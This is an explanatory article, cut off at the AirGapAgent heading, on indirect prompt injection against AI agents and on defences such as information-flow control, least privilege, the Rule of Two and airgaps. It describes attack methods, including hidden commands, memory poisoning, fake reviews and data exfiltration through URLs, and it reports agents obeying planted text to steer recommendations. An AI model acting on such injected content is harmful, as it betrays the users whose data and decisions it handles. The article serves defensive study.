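# Restricting information flow and airgapping AI agents against injected content

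## Background: how text that an agent reads can take control of it

An AI agent consists of a language model and software that runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions it requests. Agents search the web, sort inboxes, write code, pay bills and book travel. To do this, they have to read material that their users did not write, such as web pages, reviews, emails and shared files. Strangers can add text to much of this material. *Injected content* is text that an outsider plants there to change what the agent does or says. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model.

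Restricting information flow means building an agent so that untrusted text cannot reach the decisions, tools and data it could harm. Information-flow control does this by having ordinary software enforce rules about which data may influence which outputs and actions. An airgap separates two components entirely, either physically, with no link between them, or logically, with software blocking every path. Designers who use either one assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed in steering the model, and they limit what the attacker can do after that. This assumption follows fairly directly from the way agents work.

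### The agent loop

A user might ask a travel assistant to find and book a quiet hotel in Lisbon for a conference in March. The assistant can read hotel listings and their reviews, which anyone can post. It can also see the user's private calendar and documents, make bookings, and send email.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the loop that such an agent runs. Applied to the hotel request, it goes like this:

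1. The software assembles the model's *context*, which is all the text the model has in front of it when it produces its next output. At the start this holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request.
2. The model produces either an answer for the user or a *tool call*: a request that the surrounding software run a function, for example a search for Lisbon hotels on certain dates.
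3. The software recognises the tool call by its format and runs the function.
4. The software appends the result, here a page of listings with their reviews, to the conversation so far, and gives the model the whole conversation again.
5. The model chooses its next step in the light of everything it now has. It might check the calendar, open another listing, book a room or email a confirmation. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer.

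The model only produces text, and a tool call takes effect only if the application runs it. In the simplest design, which Costa and colleagues call the basic planner, the application runs every call the model requests.

Text written by strangers comes in at step 4. After the assistant fetches a page of reviews, the reviews stay in the conversation, and the model processes them again before every later decision in the task, including unrelated decisions about the calendar or email.

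### Why injected content works

Each message in the conversation has a role that identifies it as coming from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool. But the software joins all the messages into a single string before the model receives them, and the roles remain only as text in that string. Developers can train a model to give their own instructions more weight than a tool result, though this is a learned tendency that nothing in the system enforces.

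In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C attributes the whole problem to the lack of any distinction between data and instructions inside a language model. He writes that there is only the "next token", the next fragment of text for the model to predict. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, gave much the same diagnosis six months later, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. Fogel added that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions when the target is an agent.

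David C's title makes a comparison with SQL injection, the best-known injection attack in computing. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a hotel's website looks up a guest's reservation by pasting whatever name the visitor types into the middle of a query. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it. For years this let attackers read or alter entire databases through an ordinary field on a web page.

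Programmers solved SQL injection with the parameterised query. The website first sends the database a query with a placeholder for the visitor's text, such as `SELECT room FROM bookings WHERE guest = ?`. The database parses this query, which fixes the operation it will perform, and only then inserts the visitor's text at the question mark. Whatever the visitor typed, the database can treat it only as a value to compare with the names on file.

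*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups this with other old vulnerabilities in which attackers passed off data as commands. Engineers overcame buffer overflows, where input spills into memory that controls the program, with bounds checks and non-executable memory. They overcame cross-site scripting, where a visitor's text turns into active code on a web page, by encoding the text before display and restricting where code may come from. In each case, changing the structure of the system worked where getting better at recognising malicious input had not been enough.

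The same approach fails inside a language model because natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data. SQL does, so a parser can tell where the query ends and the guest's name begins. "Please send your passport details to reception before arrival" is an instruction if the user types it, but information if it appears in a hotel's listing. Models also learn in training to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and others, who found that current models have no usable separation between instructions and data, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably creates one.

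Users often want the data to steer the agent, a further difficulty that better training would not remove. For example, a user might ask an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The list is both data that a tool returns and a legitimate set of instructions. Costa and colleagues, who give this example, call such a task *data dependent*, meaning that no single sequence of tool calls and final answer solves it for every possible content of the list. An agent that ignored everything instruction-like in its tool results would be safe from injection but unable to do the task.

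David C suggests a different comparison, with the "confused deputy" of security engineering, a program that holds privileges and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The travel assistant has the user's access to the calendar, the booking system and the mailbox. A person who posts a hotel review has none of that access, but can try to use it through the assistant. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack but should not expect a complete fix. This is a judgement about the kind of model now in use, and nobody has proved that no future model could keep instructions and data apart.

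### What an attacker can damage

What is at risk depends on two properties of the data. *Integrity* is how much one can trust that no outsider wrote or altered it, and *confidentiality* concerns who may learn it. The two vary independently. Hotel reviews have low integrity, since anyone can post one, and no confidentiality. The user's passport scan has high integrity and is confidential. A calendar is also private, but its integrity is less certain than it looks if strangers can send invitations that appear in it.

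Injected content can compromise both integrity and confidentiality. If a review leads the assistant to book a hotel that the user would have rejected, integrity has failed because a stranger's text has influenced an action that should have depended on the user's wishes. If the assistant emails the user's itinerary to that stranger, confidentiality has failed as well. This confidentiality failure results from an integrity failure, because the review had to influence the email before the itinerary could be disclosed.

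An agent can leak data by sending email, but also in less obvious ways. Costa and colleagues assume in their threat model (the list of what an attacker can and cannot do) that the attacker can observe the effects of some tool calls. They note that even a web search may leave traces in a site's visitor statistics. If an agent searches for hotels near a named clinic on a particular date, the site's owner could learn something about the user's schedule.

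Bookings and emails are *consequential actions*, tool calls with effects outside the conversation. An injection can also do harm without triggering one, for example by biasing which hotel the assistant recommends. Costa and colleagues point out that a model may misread the user's intentions or make needless tool calls even when it reads only trusted data, so an agent that is secure against injection can still book a hotel for the wrong week.

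### AgentDojo

Many of the published figures on attacks and defences come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four workplaces: an office suite (email, calendar and cloud drive), a Slack team chat, a bank and a travel agency. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same workplace gives 629 security cases, 140 of them in the travel agency. In one of those, the user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London on a given date, and the attacker wants the agent to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris.

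The benchmark puts attack text in places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and lets the agent work through the task with real tool calls on simulated data. Fixed code then checks the outcome, instead of a second language model, because a good injection might hijack that model too. *Utility* is the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes, and *attack success rate* is the share of attempted injections that reach the attacker's goal. Both measures recur in later work. In 2024 the models tested completed fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attack present. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a detector lowered that to 8%.

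AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). It comes with a fixed set of attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues warned from the start that it is easy to build a defence that stops any given attack but no others, and they intended other researchers to add *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the defence in place. Developers of defences have still mostly reported results on the fixed set.

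### Filters and trained resistance

When a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data, developers try to help it by adding warnings and markers to the prompt, training it on examples of attacks, or placing a filter in front of it that looks for suspicious text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls all of these defenses heuristic because they make attacks harder but cannot guarantee protection.

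On fixed attacks they can look close to perfect. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero, and attacked them adaptively. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with over 500 human participants. Most of the defences gave way more than 90% of the time. Two of the twelve guard against jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to get forbidden output. For seven of the others, which address injection, the results were:

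| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors that flag unsafe text | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | A detector of the same general kind | 71% |

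The benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the two prompting methods and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign can therefore be 2% or 96%, depending on whether the attacker can adapt to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power, and when they attacked the detectors, they used the detector's own confidence score to guide the search. Someone posting a hotel review would rarely have either advantage. The percentages measure whether a determined attacker can get through, so 95% is not an estimate of how often an ordinary planted review would succeed. They also don't rank the defences, since the tests differed from one defence to the next. The researchers see practical value in detectors as one layer of defence, because detectors block unsophisticated attempts with little overhead. However, stacking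 several detectors did not solve the problem. Many successful injections looked like unremarkable text, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a good deal of legitimate text.

The human results make it harder to attribute the outcome to computing power. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

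Model developers have also trained models to resist injected instructions, with considerable but limited success. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and figures from November 2025 show that a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63.0%. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

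The measured attack success rate against Opus 4.5 rises with repeated attempts, but more slowly than it would if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance. In that case, at least one attempt would succeed about 38% of the time in ten tries and about 99% of the time in a hundred. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios were easy to break and others resisted nearly everything, so Narisetty and colleagues go a little too far when they read the figures as a failure probability that climbs toward certainty with repetition. This should still not reassure designers much, because anyone who can post one review can usually post a hundred, and designers do not know in advance which kind of scenario a given agent will meet.

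Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on a general Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and that none succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Zero in 129 is an excellent result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent will meet, it would still be compatible with a true rate of around 2%. The September 2026 figure for GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks per query, so roughly one in 480 succeeded. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, ranks that model as the company's most robust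 to date on an external injection benchmark.

It is hard to say how much of this would hold up against an attacker who studied the new models. Astra's 8.5% comes from 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan collected in competitions earlier in 2026, before OpenAI released the model. The internal tests use an automated attacker from the same programme that OpenAI uses in training. On the other hand, OpenAI's approach is closer to training in which developers generate fresh attacks as the model learns, the one kind that Nasr and colleagues credit with real robustness in earlier work on image classifiers. Even in that work, the robustness covered only the types of attack included in training.

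Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A travel assistant that clicks through booking sites is more like the graphical interface setting than the coding one.

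How often a model resists injected instructions varies with the task and the attacker's persistence. Whether a low rate of successful attacks is acceptable depends on the harm one could do; for example, a misleading summary of hotel reviews is tolerable, but an emailed passport scan is not. David C advises relying mainly on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that limits what the system can do whatever the model outputs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues turn this into a design rule: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They acknowledge that an agent built this way can no longer take on arbitrary tasks.

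## What injected content does to recommendations

An agent that followed Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' rule would never book a hotel because of instructions in a review. It could still recommend the wrong hotel, and the user might then book it. A recommendation requires no extra tool calls, since the agent already searches, reads the results and writes an answer. Sellers have an interest in that answer, as they have long had in where they rank in search results.

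An outsider can steer an assistant's recommendations with a command addressed to the model, an entry in the assistant's long-term memory, or content that gives no command but misleads the model, as fake reviews mislead people. All three are in use. Most researchers who count real-world attempts have not measured how those attempts affect users, and most who measure effects have done so in simulations.

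### Commands addressed to the model

The first research on steering recommendations used planted instructions. In 2024 Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, showed that such instructions could reorder the products that a chat-based search engine listed. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, then promoted invented products through commercial search engines. Kumar and Lakkaraju added text to a product's page to make the product a model's top recommendation. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, point out that the attacks by Pfrommer's and Nestaas's groups used text addressed directly to the model. This left an out-of-place instruction on the page, which most injection defences look for.

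By October 2025 people were planting such commands on the public web, though not often. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses in that month's Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. After removing tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Cases from two services that scan internet servers directly brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

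Most of these injections had nothing to do with recommendations. The largest group was meant to make automated visitors produce garbage, and thousands more came from site owners who wanted to stop scrapers from reusing their content or to unmask bots. About a tenth, 1,521 injections, were meant to manipulate reputation. Of these, 1,040 promoted a product or other content, 542 instructed the model to cite a particular source, and 502 instructed it to give a positive review. Some did more than one of these.

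Site operators placed 78% of the injections, while 1.4% were in comments and other user posts. This suggests that the travel assistant is more likely to encounter an injected command on a hotel's own website than in its reviews. People visiting the site would probably not notice the command, since 87% of the injections were invisible on the displayed page.

The commands rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages in four formats. Small models reading plain text obeyed the injection most often, in 8% of runs, while closed commercial models obeyed in 0.6% of runs overall. These rates are for summarising, so they don't carry over directly to an agent that compares products. The count of injections is also a minimum, because a search for known phrases misses unfamiliar ones, and a site can show its commands only to AI agents. The search also couldn't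 find misleading reviews that contain no command.

An injected command to promote a product can make a model less likely to recommend it. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) planted such a command in one of 40 documents about wireless earbuds and counted how often the promoted product was among a model's top two. The rate rose from 17% to 40% with GPT-4o-mini, but fell from 26% to 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 54% to 8% with Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude models seem to have penalized the product because of the command.

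The damage also spread beyond the document containing the command. In a variant that added other promotional text, Opus never recommended the product in 50 trials, even though three untouched documents about the same brand remained in the collection. When Paeng replaced the doctored document with one about a different brand, Opus recommended the product in 28% of trials. This is a small workshop paper, with 50 to 100 trials per condition on older models, but it suggests that a model may not be safe just because it stops obeying planted commands. Paeng notes that a company could in principle exploit this reaction to hurt a competitor, in which case an outsider's text would still determine the ranking.

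### Entries in an assistant's memory

Many assistants save notes, such as a user's preferred formats or the details of past projects, and add them to the context of later conversations. An outsider who gets a line into these notes through a page the user opens can influence answers weeks later.

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to try to influence what AI assistants recommend. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page, as the visitor expects, but also asks the assistant to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. Microsoft's security researchers looked at 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found over 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All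 of the companies were real businesses. Anyone could add such a button to a website with free, ready-made tools.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the entry, or whether the stored entries changed anyone's recommendations. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier after clicking such a button is hypothetical. The company says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot. The sample came from email, so it does not show how common the buttons are on the web.

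There is better evidence that an entry changes later answers once it is in memory. *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that in two of its four test tasks, answers followed a planted opinion at least 96% of the time on six small models and 91% on GPT-5.5. However, the user first had to install an add-on that the attacker supplied.

Clicking one of the buttons puts its request in the box where the user normally types, so a filter that screens only web pages and other tool results never examines it. Unless the software records that the text came from a link, the model receives it as the user's own words.

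### Content that misleads without a command

On 15 March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer rights programme exposed a black market in fake reviews aimed at AI assistants. According to Luo and Chen, the firms involved could get an invented brand into the top recommendations of mainstream Chinese assistants within hours. The industry's term for influencing AI answers, honestly or dishonestly, is *generative engine optimisation*.

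Luo and Chen tested the practice under controlled conditions. For each of 225 products, they saved ten real search results. In some of these, they replaced the leading brand's name with an invented one and changed nothing else on the page. They asked 12 models for recommendations based on the saved pages. In 275 checks with unaltered pages, no model recommended an invented brand. When the researchers altered the top three results, the invented brand appeared in 13.3% of answers from the most resistant model, Gemini 3 Flash, and in 73.8% from the least resistant. The average was 42.7%.

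A single altered page moved up to 27% of recommendations to the invented product when it came first in the search results. That figure covers only digital products and the two most susceptible of six open-weight models (models whose developers publish them for anyone to run). In any lower position, the same page succeeded only 1–4% of the time. The first position is also the one most open to content from strangers. In over half of the queries, the top result was a forum, a blog platform or another site that publishes what its users write.

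The models were fooled least often in markets they already knew. The invented brand appeared in an average of 23% of answers about phones and computers, 32% of those about hospitality and 82% of those about restaurants. Larger models were not consistently safer, and the two models that Luo and Chen tested both with and without lengthy reasoning did worse with it. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also embellished, recommending an invented screen protector and praising its reputation in terms that appeared nowhere in the altered pages. A user who checks a recommendation by reading the model's reasons may therefore be relying on claims the model made up. Most of these tests were in Chinese, but when Luo and Chen repeated three of the 15 product categories in English, eight of the 12 models came within ten percentage points of their Chinese results.

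Research agents run many searches and combine the results into a long report, but changing a single page can still mislead them. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that these agents keep returning to the same few pages. They put 176 questions to three openly available research agents, and 17–23% of the addresses the agents retrieved were on sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. In simulated attacks, adding as few as 13 words to one such page got the name the attacker was promoting into 38–51% of reports, counting only the runs in which the search engine returned the altered text.

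Press coverage of this research led an online forum about medical supplements to realise it was a target and change its moderation. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack using 460 questions adapted from similar forums. With one altered page, the agents recommended a fake compound 10% of the time.

Plain claims may even work better than commands. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) compared many ways of editing a web page so that Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 would rank a chosen business first. Statements about the business's ranking generally worked better than instructions to the model, though the size of the advantage depended on the model.

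Zendel, Levy and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Voluntary Servitude* (November 2026), using 50 requests for each of ten kinds of travel service, from taxi drivers to boutique wineries. They planted text promoting an invented firm on a page of reviews and counted how often a model named that firm as its main or only choice. The model did so 0.7% of the time with nothing planted, 66.0% with planted commands, and 60.4% with planted reviews that contained no command.

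The planted reviews reported made-up safety problems at competing firms. In most of the successful attacks, the model ruled those firms out and recommended from the rest, as a careful adviser would if the reports were true. This makes the attack hard to train away, since a model that ignored safety warnings would be a worse adviser. It also makes the reviews hard to filter. Two injection detectors in current use let through 100% and 78% of the planted reviews, compared with 54% and 16% of the planted commands.

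In the main test, planted reviews made up a quarter of the page, and the model always received that page. Both conditions favoured the attacker, but neither seems to have been essential. On a longer page, four planted reviews among 120 still succeeded 74% of the time. When a search step decided which pages the model saw, success ranged from 1% to 57%, depending mainly on how often the search picked a page with planted reviews. Results also varied by model, from 22.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 86.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Most of the six models were small or inexpensive, so the strongest current models may resist the attack better, although Luo and Chen's results are a reason not to count on it.

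Zendel and colleagues also tested four commercial browser agents on a live page they had set up, with 20 trials per attack. The planted reviews led Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Brave's assistant to choose the invented firm every time, Perplexity's Comet in 60% of trials and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. Commands worked every time on Brave and in 20% of trials on Edge, but never on Comet or Codex. Resistance to commands therefore did not protect Comet or Codex from misleading reviews.

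### From the recommendation to the user's decision

The experiments so far measure only the agent's answer, but a bad recommendation does little harm if the user ignores it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studied proactive agents, which offer suggestions without waiting for a request, and measured how often the user accepted the option an attacker wanted to sell.

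The attacker in the study is a provider, like a hotel on a booking site. It can write only the text accompanying its own listing. It cannot alter the facts in the listing, the agent's permissions or the user's data, and it knows nothing about the user. It injects the same text for everyone, telling the agent to favour the provider's option, connect that option to the user's circumstances and offer help with the next steps.

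The agent can follow such directions because it has access to the user's notes and history. If these show that the user is going to Lisbon for a conference and sleeps badly, a travel assistant can present a hotel there as suited to both needs. The hotel gets a sales pitch tailored to the user without seeing any private data.

Wang and colleagues wrote 24 kinds of task, each with two user profiles and three levels of difficulty, which makes 144 test blocks. At the easiest level the provider's option was better than its two rivals, and at the hardest it was worse in both quality and cost. They ran each block once with neutral text from the provider and once with the injected text. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models in turn played the user. The tests ran in three software environments, PARE, TGL and ProPerSim, which differ in how the assistant learns about the user. Averaged over the six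 simulated users, the results were:

| Environment | Target recommended (neutral → injected) | Target accepted (neutral → injected) | Gain in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 42.9% → 99.8% | 9.5% → 86.9% | 77.4 points |
| TGL | 47.5% → 95.6% | 15.9% → 62.8% | 47.0 points |
| ProPerSim | 36.0% → 73.5% | 27.0% → 60.6% | 33.7 points |

Acceptance rose in all 18 combinations of environment and simulated user, and the personal reasons accounted for much of the increase. When GPT-5 played both the user and the assistant in PARE, acceptance was 11.8% with neutral text, 43.8% when the injected text only favoured the target, and 79.9% when the text also directed the agent to draw on the user's circumstances. In a separate check, however, the simulated users rejected every proposal whose details did not match what they needed, no matter how much text came with it.

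The 77.4-point gain probably overstates the effect of the bias alone. With neutral text, the assistant in PARE hardly ever mentioned the user's circumstances, so the injection made it more personal as well as more biased. An honest assistant that gave personal reasons might also have won more acceptances. In ProPerSim, the assistant gave personal reasons even with neutral text, and the gain was 33.7 points, still more than a doubling.

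Wang and colleagues also tested conversations of up to five exchanges, in which the provider wanted the user to agree to something like attending an event or taking on unpaid work. The injection raised the share of users who fully agreed from 8% to 24%, though with only 25 tasks, that is a rise from two to six. It had a larger effect on the assistant, which actively supported the provider's goal in 92% of conversations, up from 32%.

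The users were all language models, so these percentages are not estimates of how often people would accept. Every target met the user's core requirements, so the experiment did not test whether an injection could sell someone a plainly unsuitable option. GPT-5 is also well behind current models, which follow injected directions less readily.

The best evidence about real people comes from a related case, in which the company that runs the assistant steers its recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive, and secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among participants who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. Only slightly more, 26.8%, did so with a chat assistant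 that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the assistant was instructed to persuade participants to choose sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, and fewer than a quarter of that group reported noticing any bias.

The 61.2% figure measures how far people follow an assistant that is already biased. An outsider would first have to bias it by injection, and the figure doesn't measure how often that works. People also have little at stake when choosing a free book, and a biased assistant may influence them much less on matters where they already hold firm views. Besides the result in its title, the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that participants who used the persuasive chatbot were more likely to notice its intent and slightly less willing to keep using it.

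### What is left to catch

When injected content hijacks an agent's action, the result is a tool call that software can check. In AgentDojo's London hotel case, the attack succeeds only if the agent makes a reservation in Paris that the user never asked for, and a rule can block that reservation.

An injection can steer a recommendation through a *text-to-text attack*, which changes only the text that the user sees and triggers no forbidden tool call. When the travel assistant searches for hotels in Lisbon, opens the listings and writes its answer, the log of tool calls can look the same whether or not planted reviews decided which hotel came first. If the user then tells the assistant to book that hotel, a safeguard that requires approval for consequential actions will let the booking through, because the user has approved it. A safeguard against leaks won't help either. In Wang and colleagues'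 experiment, integrity failed even though no private data went to the provider.

Memory is a partial exception, because the assistant has to save a planted entry before the entry can influence anything. Software can check or block the save, and users can usually review and delete what their assistant has stored.

Software can enforce a rule that a hotel review must not determine who receives an email, and it can do so without understanding the review. But reviews are supposed to affect which hotel the assistant recommends. Cutting them off from the answer would stop injected text in them from steering the recommendation, but it would also defeat the purpose of reading them. It is hard to tell how much weight a review deserves, and a list of forbidden tool calls can't determine that.

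## Deciding what the agent must not reach, and disconnecting it

A designer can decide in advance what a hotel review can affect, even though software cannot judge how much weight the review deserves. Agents often have connections that their task doesn't need. Removing one of these connections stops every injection that relies on it, whatever wording the attacker uses.

### Taking an inventory

The work starts with a list of what the agent reads, what private data it holds and what it can do. It is worth checking each connection on all three counts, because one tool often does several of these things. For the travel assistant and the request for a quiet hotel in Lisbon, the list might look like this:

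| Connection | Can outsiders write to it? | Does it hold private data? | Can it act or send data out? | Does finding a hotel require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel search and web pages | Yes | No | Yes, in search terms and page requests | Yes |
| Calendar | Yes, through invitations | Yes | Yes, by inviting people | Only the conference dates |
| Documents | Yes, through shared files | Yes | No | No |
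| Mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Booking system | Rarely | Yes, a saved card | Yes | Only once the user has chosen |
| Saved notes | Yes, if an earlier injection got in | Yes | No | Perhaps a preference for quiet rooms |

The mailbox is the most dangerous connection here. Anyone who knows the address can put text in it, it holds private messages, and the assistant can use it to send data to anyone. The assistant can find a hotel without it, so the designer can disconnect it for this task and let the booking site send the confirmation. The designer can also disconnect the documents folder, and the calendar too if the user types in the conference dates.

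Web search can leak more than what the user is looking for. A web address can contain arbitrary text, and whoever runs the site sees the address that the agent requests. An attacker who controls the agent could make it request a page on the attacker's site with the user's itinerary in the address.

Security engineers call the general principle *least privilege*, meaning that each component gets only the access its job requires. The principle predates language-model agents by decades. Agents add a new problem because some combinations of access are much more dangerous than you would expect from each one alone. Two published checks help designers spot these combinations.

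### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to the user's private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, through any mechanism that could bring an attacker's text or images to the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data.

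Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", interprets the third condition broadly. He counts any tool that can request a web page, load an image, or show the user a link to click. A single tool can meet all three conditions. A connector for GitHub, where programmers share code, could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open the user's private code, and publish changes that reveal it.

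Makers of AI products have usually responded to such attacks by closing the route the data left through. Willison points out that this doesn't help people who assemble their own agents from tools by different makers, since no maker controls the combination. He advises them to avoid combining all three capabilities.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

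- **[A]** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **[B]** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **[C]** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means taking a consequential action, such as a booking or a deletion. A new session starts with an empty context. If a task requires all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, a person's approval or another reliable check.

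The trifecta covers only data theft. An assistant that reads reviews and books rooms, but has no access to private data and can't send messages, would avoid the trifecta and could still be tricked into booking the wrong hotel. The Rule of Two catches this case if the designer counts a booking account with a saved card as a sensitive system. Otherwise, the designer would conclude that the assistant has only A and C, which the rule permits.

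The travel assistant fails both checks. It reads reviews (A), can see the calendar and the passport scan (B), and can book rooms and send email (C). The designer could remove A by limiting the assistant to listings from trusted sources, but then it would have no reviews. Removing B would mean taking away the calendar, the documents and the saved card, so the user would have to make the booking. Meta also uses a travel assistant as an example, and its design restricts C. A person confirms every action, such as a reservation or a deposit, and the assistant opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned, never ones it composed itself.

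Restricting C keeps the assistant useful, but the same model still has access to both the reviews and the user's private data. A planted review can still determine which hotel the user is asked to confirm. Meta says the rule does not address misinformation in the agent's response, and acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

### Physical airgaps and one-way links

In ordinary networks, the strictest way to disconnect a computer is a physical airgap. The machine has no cable or radio link to any outside network, and people carry data in and out by hand. Operators of industrial control systems and classified networks use airgaps so that an attacker on the internet cannot reach their machines over a network. Removable media can still carry an attack in. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, crossed airgaps on USB drives to reach the equipment that controlled Iran's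 uranium centrifuges.

Organisations that need a continuous one-way flow of data can install a *data diode*, a link with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so that no software fault can reverse the flow. The right direction depends on what needs protection. A power station can send readings to head office through a diode that lets nothing back in, which protects the integrity of its controls. An intelligence agency can bring public documents into a classified network through a diode that lets nothing out. This protects confidentiality, though a harmful document can still enter.

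Few agents can be physically airgapped, since most use a model that runs on its maker's servers. Designers instead rely on logical airgaps, in which software blocks the paths between the agent and what it must not reach. They can deny the agent all network access and give it files collected beforehand. They can permit a short list of destinations and have software outside the agent refuse the rest. They can also divide the work between separate sessions or processes, turn off tools, or withhold data.

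Separate sessions keep text injected in one task from reaching others. If the assistant reads reviews in one session and arranges the user's calendar in another, its context doesn't contain the reviews when it handles the calendar. The review article *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes separate contexts as effective, but notes that they make it harder for an agent to combine information from different sources. Much of travel planning requires combining information this way, such as fitting a hotel's check-in times around the user's meetings.

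Designers can also turn tools off partway through a session. Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then open internal systems, provided that it loses the ability to communicate at that point and doesn't get it back. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a mathematical proof for a related design, in which the agent loses every tool an injection could exploit as soon as it first reads untrusted content.

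A useful agent has to let what it reads affect what it does, so Dongol can't use a traditional definition of security, which would forbid untrusted content from having any influence. Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitoring software but has a model that never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is *relatively secure* if it has no leaks that the reference agent doesn't also have. For example, if the plan involves telling a hotel the user's travel dates, that disclosure doesn't count against the agent.

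The proof, which Dongol checked with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, shows that an agent is relatively secure if it permanently loses the exploitable tools when it first reads untrusted content. The proof holds for every plan, but it assumes that each injection requests a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It does not cover an injection that unfolds over several calls. Under this design, the travel assistant would lose its booking and email tools when it opened the first review, and the user would then have to book by hand or start a new session.

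### Withholding data: AirGapAgent

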